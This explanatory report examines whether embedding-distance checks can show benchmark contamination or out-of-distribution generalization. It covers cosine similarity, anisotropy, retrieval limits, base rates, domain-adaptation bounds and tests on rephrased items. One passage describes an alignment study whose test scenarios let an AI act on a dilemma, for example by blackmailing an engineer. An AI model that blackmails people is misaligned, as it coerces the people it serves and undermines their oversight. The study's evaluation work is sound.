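# Embedding Distance as a Check for Benchmark Contamination and Out-of-Distribution Generalization

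## What embedding-distance controls measure and what they are used to claim

An embedding-distance control measures how close a model's training data is to the items in a test. The distances are calculated between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a second model produces to represent each item. Researchers cite these distances to show either that the test did not leak into the training data or that the test is unlike the training data, so that a good score on it is evidence of generalization.

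Machine learning models learn from a training set, a collection of examples such as web pages, solved problems or labelled images. Large language models train first on a huge body of text (pretraining), then on smaller, more selective datasets (fine-tuning). Researchers evaluate the finished model on a test set, a separate collection of problems that should be new to it. A benchmark is a test set that many groups share, with fixed scoring rules, so that they can compare models.

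A benchmark is contaminated when the training data contains its test items, or equivalent material, so that the score overstates ability on unseen problems. Definitions vary in breadth. Ravaut, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models*, count any leakage of evaluation data into the training data. Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, require that the leak carry a signal about the correct answer to at least one test item. Their definition includes paraphrased copies but excludes practice on related datasets, which they classify as "prior task understanding". Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, consider a training item a duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the first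 is enough to solve the second, whether or not anyone copied it.

### Four relations between a training item and a test item

An invented test item reads, "Mira fills 7 boxes with 12 candles each and gives 9 candles away. How many candles are left?" The answer is 7 × 12 − 9 = 75. A training set could contain any of the following.

| Relation | Training item | What a model could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
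| Exact duplicate | The same problem, word for word, on a homework forum | The method and, if the forum gives it, the answer |
| Semantic duplicate | "A baker makes 7 trays of 12 rolls and burns 9 rolls. How many good rolls are there?" | The method: multiply, then subtract |
| Same domain | "A bus leaves at 14:10 and drives for 95 minutes. When does it arrive?" | How word problems work in general |
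| Same topic only | A shop's page about scented candles in boxes of 12 | Nothing that helps with the calculation |

Contamination by semantic duplicates, such as the baker problem, is soft contamination.

Distinguishing a semantic duplicate from an item in the same domain takes judgement. For example, a problem that reduces to 6 × 15 − 4 might use the same method as a test item with different numbers, and a school workbook contains hundreds of such problems. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training item as a semantic duplicate if it poses the same task as the test item, poses a more general task that includes it, or supplies the key insight. Palavalli and colleagues would classify much of the workbook as prior task understanding. Two auditors who agree on what each text in a corpus contains can therefore report different contamination rates.

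The table also shows that a good distance measure must place the baker problem close to the test item and the candle shop's page far from it. It must do so even though the page shares "candles", "boxes" and "12" with the test item, while the baker problem shares little beyond its numbers.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

Developers can also check for contamination with n-gram overlap, canary strings and rewritten items. Two texts have n-gram overlap when they share a run of n consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words), and a long shared run suggests copying. A canary string is a unique marker that benchmark authors put in their files so that developers can filter the files out of training data and others can test whether a model was trained on them. Rewritten items are test questions with changed wording or numbers, used to check whether a model still scores as well.

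N-gram overlap catches the forum copy of the candle problem but misses the version about the baker. Embeddings are attractive because, as Ravaut and colleagues point out, they are less sensitive to changes in wording. An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a model assigns to a text or image, with nearby vectors for items the model treats as similar. A typical text embedding model is a neural network that splits the text into tokens, computes a vector for each token in its context, and combines these into one vector of fixed length, often several hundred numbers long.

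Training determines which texts end up close together. In contrastive training, a common method, developers supply pairs that belong together, such as a question and its answer or an image and its caption. They adjust the network so that the vectors of matching items are close together and those of mismatched items are far apart. Closeness therefore reflects whatever relation linked the items in the training pairs. The network does not learn to place two problems close together because the same method solves both, unless doing so helps match the training pairs.

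The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings **a** and **b**:

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖)

The numerator is the dot product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths. Suppose each embedding has only two numbers. The test item's embedding is (3, 4), and two training items have the embeddings (4, 3) and (5, 0). All three vectors have length 5.

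- For (4, 3), the cosine is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 24/25 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees.
- For (5, 0), it is (3 × 5 + 4 × 0) / (5 × 5) = 15/25 = 0.6, an angle of about 53 degrees.

A value of 1 means the same direction. Length doesn't affect the result, so doubling (4, 3) to (8, 6) leaves it at 0.96. Many systems first scale every embedding to length 1, which makes the cosine equal to the dot product. *RULER* (2026), a method for verifying that a model has forgotten data, does this. Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity, which gives 0.04 and 0.4 here.

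A contamination check needs one number per test item. Nearest-neighbour similarity is the highest cosine similarity between a test item t and any item x in the training set D, where E(x) stands for the embedding of x:

s(t) = max over x in D of cos(E(t), E(x))

If the two training items above were the whole training set, s(t) would be 0.96. Some researchers average over several neighbours instead. *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (2026) scores a piece of code as 1 minus its mean cosine similarity to the k nearest training samples, with k from 1 to 100. When k = 1, the score is 1 − s(t).

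### From distances to a verdict

The procedure has four steps.

1. Run one embedding model over every training item and every test item, cutting long documents into chunks. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight H100 processors for 260 gigabytes of text.
2. Retrieve the nearest training items for each test item. Once the training embeddings exist, a single matrix multiplication does this, as *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) notes.
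3. Compare each similarity with a threshold and flag the items above it.
4. Remove the flagged training items, which is decontamination, or drop the affected test items, or leave the data alone and report the similarities.

The main difficulty is choosing the threshold, because what a cosine similarity of 0.8 means depends on the embedding model and on how similar texts in the field already are. Ravaut and colleagues describe Open-Platypus, a fine-tuning dataset whose developers screened out test questions with a similarity above 0.8 to any training item. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) also uses 0.8, but for a different reason. Security texts resemble one another by default, partly because they share terminology, so the developers raised the threshold to 0.8.

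Embedding distances are easier to interpret against a baseline from the data itself. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) sampled 5,000 images from a corpus of 1.85 million, measured each image's distance to its nearest neighbour in the same corpus, and set the threshold at the 1st percentile of those distances. For one embedding model, this was a cosine distance of 0.0180, or a similarity of 0.982. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) compares each evaluation prompt's nearest-neighbour similarity to the training data with the same measure among training prompts. The evaluation prompts were only slightly less similar to the training data than training prompts were to one another, which the evaluation prompts' cosine similarities alone would not have shown.

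Another option is to use embeddings only as a first filter. *TRACER* (2026), a contamination detector for code models, sets two similarity thresholds. It counts pairs above the upper threshold as duplicates, discards pairs below the lower one, and sends the rest to an LLM judge, a language model that classifies each pair as duplicate or not.

Any such filter can make two kinds of error: flagging an item that has no duplicate (a false alarm) and passing an item that has one (a miss). Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, 50 of which have a semantic duplicate in the training data, and the filter flags 80 items, 40 of them correctly. It has raised 40 false alarms and missed 10 items with duplicates. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 40/80 = 0.5. Recall is the share of items with duplicates that the filter catches, 40/50 = 0.8. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall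 / (precision + recall), here about 0.62. Lowering the threshold never lowers recall, but it usually lowers precision.

### Three inferences from the result

Researchers draw three different conclusions from these distances:

- A training item lies near the test item, so the test item leaked.
- No training item lies near, so nothing leaked.
- The test items lie far from the training data, so the test is out-of-distribution (OOD), and success on it shows generalization.

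OOD means that the test items come from a different distribution than the training data, in a respect that the researcher must name.

A researcher can infer leakage from a near item only if the chosen threshold has high precision in the field being studied. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* shows how precision can fail even at a similarity of 0.982, because chest X-rays taken from the same angle look much alike whoever the patient is. It describes its flag as marking "an extreme near-neighbour, not a verified duplicate", and the researchers also inspected the flagged pairs by eye. Searches of real text corpora also turn up many near items that are not duplicates. Such false alarms are tolerable in a filter that only deletes training data, because each one removes a single training example, but they would make an accusation of leakage unsound.

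Recent papers more commonly claim that nothing leaked, often in a short appendix. *Icon²* (2025) supplements a search for shared 13-grams with an embedding check to "further validate the absence of data leakage". *PERSONA* (2026) compares the 400 prompts it uses to extract personality traits with 800 test scenarios. It reports a maximum of 0.21 on BERTScore, a similarity measure based on token embeddings, and takes this to confirm that no significant leakage occurred.

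This inference depends mainly on high recall, because a low score rules out a semantic duplicate only if the embedding model reliably places such duplicates above the threshold. None of these checks tests that on known duplicates. In the invented benchmark above, 10 of the 920 items that pass the filter still have a duplicate. The objection does not apply to some more modest claims. In *Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?* (2026), no test question reaches 0.8 against any training question or subtitle on four measures based on word statistics. The paper concludes that direct reuse of the training text does not drive performance. Word statistics are a reasonable tool for checking direct reuse, but they would be of little use for detecting a baker problem.

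The search must also cover the training data relevant to the claim. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports a similarity of 24.1% between its benchmark questions and its fine-tuning questions, and concludes that the gains from training do not come from contamination. Checking the fine-tuning data is sensible for a claim about gains over the untuned model, since both versions share any contamination from pretraining. The same figure could not show that the model's absolute score is free of contamination, because it does not cover the pretraining data.

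Averaging similarities can also hide copied test items. *MathAgent* (2026), a method for generating mathematics problems, measures each test problem's similarity to its nearest neighbour in the training data and averages the results over the test set. Its average is no higher than that of other training sets, and for most test sets it is lower, so *MathAgent* infers that there was no additional leakage. But if 95 of 100 test items score 0.5 and five are exact copies at 1.0, the average is still only 0.525. To reveal such copies, a paper would have to report the individual maxima, or at least the top of their distribution, along with the mean. Even the maxima become less useful as the corpus grows, since *MathAgent* observes that in mathematical data they drift towards 1.0 at large scales and then distinguish little.

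Inferring generalization from embedding distance requires the most conditions to hold. All the conditions for ruling out leakage apply, since a missed duplicate would explain the model's success. The distance must also reflect the way in which the test is supposed to be new, and the rest of the training data must not contain other material that teaches the same thing. That last condition can fail even if the training data contains no copies of test items, a problem that researchers on image models have described as domain contamination.

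Papers use different criteria for calling test data OOD. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026), on models that write programs, treats a shift towards larger nearest-neighbour distances as confirmation that its test sets are strictly OOD. *OODBench* (2026) counts data as OOD for a model when its estimated semantic overlap with the training corpus is statistically negligible. For closed models, whose corpora outsiders cannot search, it uses a drop in performance instead, so it would miss OOD data if the model generalized to it perfectly. *HyperTransport* (2026), a method for steering image generators towards a described concept, sorts its test concepts into thirds by distance from the nearest training concept and reads the farthest third as "clear extrapolation". This ranking is relative, so even the farthest third could lie inside the training distribution.

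Shabtay, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) take more care in *Watch and Learn*. They trained models to infer a hidden rule from example images, then measured how far each benchmark's images lay from the training images. On their scale, 0% is the distance to held-out images from the same training source, and 100% is the distance to ordinary photographs. Most benchmarks fell between 70% and 170%. Tasks built on CLEVR, a set of computer-drawn scenes that was also a training source, scored 8%, with 93% of their images above 0.95 similarity to a training image, so the researchers excluded them. These measurements are good evidence against memorized pictures but weaker evidence that the rules were new. For example, the training data includes arithmetic on numbers at the corners of a triangle, and some benchmark tasks require the model to work out an arithmetic operation from examples. An image embedding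 has no obvious way to capture that similarity.

At least one paper acknowledges the limits of this check. *Learning ω-Powered Conditional Distributions with Importance-Weighted Flow Matching* (2026) tests whether an image generator reproduces its training images. It finds few suspicious matches, but adds that low rates of such matches "do not by themselves establish generalization".

A paper can also claim novelty without measuring embedding distance. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Anthropic's Claude models on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. They tested the models in scenarios where the AI itself faces the dilemma and can act on it, for instance by blackmailing an engineer. They call the training data OOD with respect to the test and say that the two differ in who faces the dilemma and whether the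 model advises or acts. Readers can dispute whether those differences are large enough, which is hard to do when the difference is given as a cosine of 0.4.

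## What theory says an embedding distance can and cannot show

### Cosine similarity depends on training

A cosine of 0.4 has no fixed meaning, because the value depends on how the embedding model was trained. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) demonstrates this with a recommender system simple enough to solve exactly. A table X records which users have consumed which items. The model learns two matrices, A and B, so that XABᵀ is close to X. Each row of B is an item's embedding, each row of XA is a user's embedding, and their dot product predicts how well the item suits the user.

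Training minimizes the prediction error plus a penalty on large numbers, weighted by λ. One common version is:

‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²

A and B enter this formula only through their product. Multiplying a column of A by any positive number and dividing the matching column of B by the same number therefore leaves the error and the penalty unchanged. In matrix terms, (AD)(D⁻¹Bᵀ) = ABᵀ for any invertible diagonal matrix D. The predictions stay the same, but the cosines between items do not. In this invented example, each row describes the same user and the same two items:

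| User | Item 1 | Item 2 | Predicted scores | Cosine between the items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (3, 4) | (5, 0) | 7 and 5 | 0.60 |
| (1, 10) | (3, 0.4) | (5, 0) | 7 and 5 | 0.99 |
| (10, 1) | (0.3, 4) | (0.5, 0) | 7 and 5 | 0.07 |

All three rows solve the training problem equally well, so the data give no reason to prefer one cosine over another. Steck and colleagues show that in the extreme case where the embeddings have as many dimensions as there are items, one permitted choice of D gives every pair of different items a cosine of 0. An auditor searching those embeddings would find no near neighbours, however similar the items were, and could wrongly conclude that nothing had leaked. A different penalty, λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²), removes the freedom to choose D and makes the cosines unique, though not necessarily the best measure of similarity in meaning.

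The proof covers only linear models. Steck and colleagues expect similar or larger problems in deep networks, but *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) argues that most modern embedding models avoid the problem of an arbitrary D. Contrastive training usually holds every item embedding at length 1, and rescaling the columns would break that constraint. Scaling vectors to length 1 only after training doesn't help, because the embeddings already reflect an arbitrary D.

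The reply is convincing for models built to produce embeddings, but much less so for internal vectors from a model trained for another purpose. Even for contrastive models, it shows only that the cosine is well defined. A test item can still have a near neighbour under one good embedding model but not under another trained on different pairs.

### Crowded embeddings and whitening

Embeddings often bunch together in a narrow cone instead of spreading out in all directions, a property called anisotropy. Unrelated texts then have high cosine similarity. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, measured this in 19 models, four of which appear here:

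| Model | Mean cosine of random pairs | Share of variance in the largest dimension |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, a language model | 0.996 | 41.1% |
| E5-large, an embedding model | 0.696 | 0.2% |
| BGE-large, an embedding model | 0.308 | 0.2% |
| all-mpnet-base, an embedding model | 0.016 | 0.3% |

Open-Platypus used a similarity threshold of 0.8. That is far above the average similarity of random pairs for all-mpnet-base, but only about 0.1 above the average for E5-large. With GPT-2, the same threshold would flag almost every pair, so a flag would be no evidence of leakage.

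A model can give random pairs high scores and still rank neighbours well. E5-large's vectors share a large common component, which raises every cosine, but their variation is spread over many dimensions. On models like this, Parupudi found that no simple alternative to cosine did usefully better. A researcher can therefore keep the ranking and calibrate only the threshold, as the audit of medical images did. In GPT-2, however, one coordinate dominates the dot product, which distorts the ranking itself.

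Whitening addresses both problems. It shifts and rescales the embeddings so that they are centred on zero and vary equally in every direction. *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* applies this formula to an embedding h:

z = (Λ + εI)^(−1/2) Uᵀ (h − μ)

Here μ is the mean training embedding. The columns of U are the directions along which the training embeddings vary independently, Λ holds the variance along each, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The formula subtracts the mean, rotates the result onto those directions, and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation.

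Suppose the mean is (10, 0), the directions are already the two axes, and the standard deviations are 4 and 0.5. Two texts have the embeddings (14, 0.5) and (14, −0.5), with a cosine of 0.997. Subtracting the mean gives (4, 0.5) and (4, −0.5), with a cosine of 0.97. Dividing by the standard deviations gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a cosine of 0. The texts differ as much as typical texts do in the second direction, but the larger values in the first direction had hidden this. The researchers who studied code vulnerabilities whitened their embeddings for a similar reason. A vulnerable function and its repaired version may differ by a few tokens, and the researchers expected general code structure to obscure that difference.

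Such corrections can also remove useful information. Parupudi tested a simpler correction, which deletes the ten directions with the most variance. On nine models with crowded embeddings, the rank correlation between cosine and the datasets' similarity labels rose from 0.324 to 0.417, while on ten models with well-spread embeddings it fell by 0.014. Whitening also makes the cosine depend on the corpus used to estimate μ and Λ, so the same two texts can get a different cosine in an audit that uses another corpus.

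### What a fixed number of dimensions can retrieve

The number of entries in an embedding limits which groups of neighbours a search can return. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, consider n documents with embeddings of length 1 and d dimensions. They ask that for every possible group of k documents, some query vector scores all k above all the rest by at least 2γ. If C(n, k) is the number of such groups, this requires:

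C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d, or d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

The proof compares volumes. Any two different groups of k documents each contain a document the other lacks, so their queries must rank those two documents in opposite orders. Given the required margin, the two query vectors are therefore at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the queries then do not overlap, and all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. The number of groups cannot exceed the ratio of the large ball's volume to that of a small one, which is (1 + 1/γ)^d.

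For a million documents and γ = 0.1, the lower bound is 12 dimensions when k = 2, 425 when k = 100 and 3,296 when k = 1,000. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096 dimensions. Practical requirements are higher than the bound. When the researchers optimized the vectors directly on the test data, with no language involved, 100 documents needed more than 18 dimensions for k = 2, where the bound is 4.

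The theorem is weaker evidence against contamination checks than it may appear. A search for one copy of each test item needs only k = 1, and the same formula then gives just 9 dimensions for a billion documents. The bound becomes relevant when a test item has hundreds of duplicates, or when the same vectors must work for many definitions of a duplicate, such as sharing a method, a key fact or an insight. The theorem doesn't identify which groups a given model will miss or cover searches that tolerate some mistakes.

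Results on the accompanying test, LIMIT, are a more direct cause for concern. Its 50,000 short documents each list things that a person likes. Its 1,000 queries each ask who likes a given thing, and two documents answer each query. Leading embedding models struggled to place even 20% of the correct documents among their top 100 results. In a version with only 46 documents, the best model found fewer than 60% of the correct ones in its top two. Dimension alone cannot explain that failure, because directly optimized vectors solved the small version with 12 dimensions. When the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro was given all 46 documents and all 1,000 queries at once, it answered every query correctly.

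A chunk of training data that contains a test problem among much other material resembles a LIMIT document, because only one detail matters but the embedding must summarize the whole text. An embedding search can miss such a chunk, so finding no near neighbour does not rule out a leak. Adding an LLM judge does not solve this problem, because the judge evaluates only the pairs that the search retrieves.

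### Changed numbers and negation

Small edits can change a problem's answer while leaving nearly all its wording intact. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 embedding models on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" Each question came with two answers that differed only in a number, for example a 20% stake and a 5% stake. The models placed the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Models built on large language models averaged 56%, and older designs averaged 51%.

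Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, found related failures in 24 models, including recent ones. They tested whether closer quantities have closer embeddings, for example whether the embedding of 2 metres is closer to that of 2.5 metres than to that of 7 metres. The models ordered 68% of these comparisons correctly, against 50% by chance. Two widely used models rated 2.5 metres as more similar to 7.5 metres than to 3 metres, apparently because 2.5 and 7.5 look more alike as text. Training a linear model to reweight the embedding dimensions barely improved the ordering, so the cosine formula was not the main cause.

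Some of the evidence that embeddings handle negation especially poorly comes from flawed tests. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives a typical example, using a long sentence about grant funding that "may be available". The original sentence had a cosine of 0.96 with a version that changed this to "may very well be available", and 0.98 with a negated version. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that most general-purpose models fail a similar test with a headline, its paraphrase and its negation. But people usually negate a sentence by changing a word or two and paraphrase it by replacing most of the words, so these comparisons cannot separate sensitivity to meaning from sensitivity to wording.

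Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, compared paraphrases with statements that reversed the original's meaning, with and without matching the amount of shared wording. Without matching, most comparisons scored every reversal as more similar to the original than every paraphrase. With matching, the two strongest of nine model configurations ranked a paraphrase above a reversal 79% to 90% of the time. Each condition had only ten pairs.

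In *ALEE*, Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026) altered one element of an English text and checked whether a translation of the original was closer to the original than to the altered version. Negation was again not the hardest case, since models detected it more reliably than swapped roles ("who did what to whom") or words replaced by antonyms or more general terms. Accuracy fell by about 16% from single sentences to paragraphs, though the edit still affected only one sentence.

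However, better models do not make a fixed threshold reliable. Frias tested five cut-offs used in AI software, and the average of the accuracies on matching and non-matching pairs never exceeded 70%. One deployed system that checks whether a rewritten instruction has kept its meaning accepted all 56 harmful changes. One change replaced "withhold the study drug" with "administer the study drug", and the two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.96.

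Insensitivity to numbers is partly useful for contamination checks, because it keeps a semantic duplicate with different numbers close to the test item. The drawback is false alarms wherever the number or a single word determines the answer. If Mira receives 9 more candles instead of giving 9 away, the calculation becomes 7 × 12 + 9, although the wording barely changes. If an embedding model places this altered problem closer to the original than it places the baker problem, which needs the original calculation, any threshold that flags the baker problem will also flag the altered one.

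### Corpus size and base rates

A large corpus produces near neighbours by chance. Suppose a test item and an unrelated training item exceed the similarity threshold with probability p. If the N comparisons are independent, the probability that at least one exceeds it is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = one in a million and N = one million, this is 1 − 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 0.63. In a benchmark of 1,000 items, about 630 would have a training item above the threshold even if nothing had leaked. With ten million training items the probability exceeds 0.9999, and with 100,000 it is about 0.10.

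Real texts are not independent. A corpus may contain thousands of near-identical pages, which reduces the number of effectively separate comparisons, and a test item on a popular topic has a higher p than average. The formula still explains why nearest-neighbour similarity tends to rise with corpus size, as *MathAgent* observed. This effect makes comparisons between training sets of different sizes misleading, because the smaller set will look more distant from the test even if it is no less related to it.

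With one test item and a million training items, the chance of a coincidental match stays below 5% only if p, the chance that an unrelated pair exceeds the threshold, is below about 5 in 100 million. Checking a few thousand unrelated pairs cannot establish a rate that low. Even if none of 10,000 pairs exceeds the threshold, the 95% upper limit on p is about 3 in 10,000.

The second problem is the rarity of duplicates. Suppose a search examines 1,000,000 training items, 400 of which duplicate some test item. The filter catches all 400 but also flags 1% of the rest:

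- False alarms: 999,600 × 0.01 = 9,996
- Total flags: 9,996 + 400 = 10,396
- Precision: 400 / 10,396 = 3.8%

More than 96% of the flagged items are not duplicates, even though the filter has perfect recall and a false-alarm rate that sounds low. Reaching 50% precision would require a false-alarm rate of 0.04%. A second check helps much more on the flagged items than it would on the whole corpus. If an LLM judge keeps every true duplicate and wrongly accepts 1% of the others, about 100 false alarms remain and precision rises to 80%. This assumes the judge's errors are unrelated to the filter's, which is optimistic because the two models may well misclassify the same pairs.

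These calculations mainly weaken the inference that a nearby item in embedding space indicates a leak. They also mean that precision measured on a test set with equal numbers of duplicates and non-duplicates will not hold for a real corpus, where duplicates may make up a small fraction of a percent.

### What a bound on test error says about distance

Claims about OOD generalization appear to have support from learning theory, which connects error on new data to the difference between distributions. The standard result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It concerns classifiers with two possible outputs that learn from a source distribution S and face a target distribution T. For every classifier h in a class H, with probability at least 1 − δ:

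ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(U_S, U_T) + 4√[(2v log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m] + λ

The terms are as follows.

- ε_T(h) is the classifier's error rate on the target distribution, which the researcher wants to limit.
- ε_S(h) is its error rate on the source distribution.
- d(U_S, U_T) is the divergence between two samples of unlabelled items. For any two classifiers in H, it compares how often they disagree on source items with how often they disagree on target items. The divergence is twice the largest such gap over all pairs of classifiers.
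- The square-root term allows for estimating the divergence from m items per distribution. The VC dimension v measures how flexible the classifiers in H are.
- λ is the lowest combined error, on source and target together, that any single classifier in H achieves.

The divergence in this bound compares whole distributions and depends on the classifiers that the tested model could have learned, whereas nearest-neighbour similarity compares individual items and depends on a separate embedding model. Suppose the training data covers the interval from 0 to 1 densely, every test item lies between 0.50 and 0.51, and H contains all intervals. Every test item has a very close neighbour, but a classifier that outputs 1 only between 0.50 and 0.51 disagrees with one that always outputs 0 on 1% of the training distribution and on the whole test distribution. The divergence is therefore 1.98, almost its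 maximum of 2.

An embedding model may also place two sets of data far apart when the divergence between them is zero. This can happen if every test photograph is much brighter than the training photographs but no classifier in H responds to brightness.

Even if we computed the correct divergence, λ would still be unknown. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes it as impossible to estimate, and *PAC-Bayesian Domain Adaptation Bounds for Multiclass Learners* (2022) notes that researchers typically cannot compute it directly. λ depends on the correct answers for the target distribution, whereas an embedding distance uses only the inputs.

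Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, constructed a case where this missing term decides the outcome. Source items lie between −1 and 0, and the correct label is 1 only above −½. Target items lie between 1 and 2, and the correct label is 1 only below 1½. The two sets do not overlap, yet a rule that outputs 1 only between −½ and 1½ labels every item in both sets correctly.

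Now suppose an embedding adds 1 to every source item and subtracts 1 from every target item. Both sets then fill the interval from 0 to 1, so the distance between the distributions is zero. But the correct label is 1 above ½ for source items and 1 below ½ for target items. At every point, any classifier that uses this embedding is wrong on exactly one of the source and target items. Its source and target errors therefore always add up to 1, and a classifier that labels every source item correctly gets every target item wrong.

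An upper bound also cannot rank tests by difficulty. Suppose a classifier has a source error of 0.05, λ is 0.05, and the samples are large enough to ignore the square-root term. If half the divergence is 0.20 for test A and 0.60 for test B, the bounds on error are 0.30 and 0.70. The actual errors could be 0.25 on A and 0.05 on B, which would make the more distant test easier. *Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that the bound is loose because it uses the worst pair of classifiers, whether or not training would produce them.

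For large neural networks, the bound may be too loose to limit the error rate. With a VC dimension of one million and a million items per sample, the square-root term alone is about 21, while an error rate cannot exceed 1. The theorem also does not directly cover language models that write free-form answers.

Researchers therefore have to test whether distance tracks difficulty in each field. In the study of code vulnerabilities, for instance, later code lay farthest from the training data, but accuracy fell most on code from unfamiliar projects.

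## Tests on pairs whose relation is known

To count an embedding filter's misses and false alarms, researchers need pairs of texts whose relation they already know. They can reword or translate test items to make related pairs, then add pairs of unrelated items. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran an early, widely cited experiment of this kind in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*.

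### Rephrased and translated test items

Yang and colleagues asked a strong language model such as GPT-4 to reword each test item. They ran an existing detector, such as n-gram overlap, on the reworded item and had it reworded again if the detector flagged it. The rewording was fairly light. In a school mathematics problem about a woman who sells duck eggs, "breakfast" became "morning meal", but the woman, the ducks and all the numbers stayed the same. Training on the reworded items raised benchmark scores sharply, so the researchers counted them as contamination.

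Their main comparison used three subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of general knowledge. For each subject, they paired 100 test items with their rephrased versions and added 100 random pairs. Two small embedding models, one English and one multilingual, flagged every pair with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5. The table gives the F1 scores, with the number of rephrased pairs flagged, out of 100, in brackets.

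| Subject and type of copy | English embeddings | Multilingual embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract algebra, rephrased in English | 0.985 (99) | 0.934 (99) |
| Abstract algebra, in Chinese | 0.179 (10) | 0.939 (100) |
| Sociology, rephrased in English | 0.985 (98) | 0.985 (97) |
| Sociology, in Chinese | 0.020 (1) | 1.000 (100) |
| US history, rephrased in English | 0.805 (70) | 0.111 (6) |
| US history, in Chinese | 0 (0) | 0.985 (99) |

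Yang and colleagues published only the F1 scores, but the counts can be calculated from them if each subject's tests shared the same random pairs. Identical texts have a cosine of 1, so a filter finds all 100 exact copies, and an F1 below 1 on those copies must come from false alarms. In US history, the multilingual model scored 0.990 on exact copies, which means two false alarms. With the same two false alarms, its F1 of 0.111 on rephrased items means it found six of the 100.

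The failures in the table are therefore almost entirely misses. The English model found at most 10 of 100 Chinese copies in any subject, so a low similarity from that model was no evidence that a translated test item was absent. In US history, the multilingual model missed nearly all the English rewordings but found 99 of the 100 Chinese copies, and the paper doesn't explain why. This single result is weaker evidence than the English model's failure on Chinese in all three subjects.

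Yang and colleagues ran the same test on HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python programming tasks. With embeddings from CodeLlama, a language model for code, and a threshold of 0.9, F1 was 0.903 for solutions rewritten in Python but only 0.438 for solutions rewritten in C. The C score corresponds to finding 30 of the 100 copies. Flagging all 200 pairs would have scored 0.667. The English text model did better on C, scoring 0.774 with a threshold of 0.6, even though it was not built for code.

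Translation also defeats detectors that query the trained model instead of searching its data. *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024) trained two language models on three benchmarks translated into seven languages. A statistical test for memorized benchmark text gave a p-value below 0.05 in one of the 42 combinations, fewer than the two expected by chance. Even on untranslated items, the test detected contamination in only two of six cases.

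### Why no single threshold worked

Yang and colleagues also measured how similar the questions within each subject are to one another, and found large differences between subjects. A similarity threshold of 0.8 could work for abstract algebra, but it would miss rephrased sociology questions. Lowering it to 0.4 would flag many pairs of unrelated algebra questions.

The algebra scores in the table look good at a threshold of 0.5 because the test compared each item with very few others. The English model raised two false alarms on 100 random algebra pairs. At that rate, if comparisons were independent, a test item compared with 100 unrelated algebra questions would have about an 87% chance of at least one false alarm.

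An auditor could choose a separate threshold for each subject. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* does this for security, raising the threshold to 0.8. It also uses an LLM judge to check a sample of the matches, and warns that the results remain sensitive to the threshold.

Even within one subject, the best threshold depends on how much wording the two texts share. In Frias's small test of paraphrases and reversed statements, the best thresholds for pairs with much and with little shared wording differed by 0.11 to 0.56, depending on the embedding model and task. Frias then tried a rule that used both cosine similarity and shared wording. Its accuracy, averaged over matching and non-matching pairs, was 75% on the texts used to fit it but 53% on texts written separately, where guessing would give 50%.

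The choice of embedding model also matters. Spiesberger and colleagues applied the familiar cut-off of 0.8 with UniXcoder, an embedding model for code, and caught only 0.2% of the duplicate pairs they had confirmed for a benchmark of simple Python tasks.

### Adding an LLM judge

Yang and colleagues proposed a two-stage method, the LLM decontaminator, that needs no similarity threshold:

1. For each test item, an embedding search retrieves the k most similar training items.
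2. A strong language model such as GPT-4 reads the test item beside each retrieved item and decides whether the training item is a rephrased version of it.

The search keeps the number of pairs manageable. With 1,000 test items, a corpus of a million items and k = 10, the judge reads 10,000 pairs instead of a billion.

On the MMLU pairs, the method scored between 0.94 and 0.99 on rephrased and translated items, with no false alarms. On HumanEval it scored 0.995 for Python, 0.974 for C and 0.980 for JavaScript. Its lowest score was 0.94 on rephrased sociology questions, where it missed about 11 of 100.

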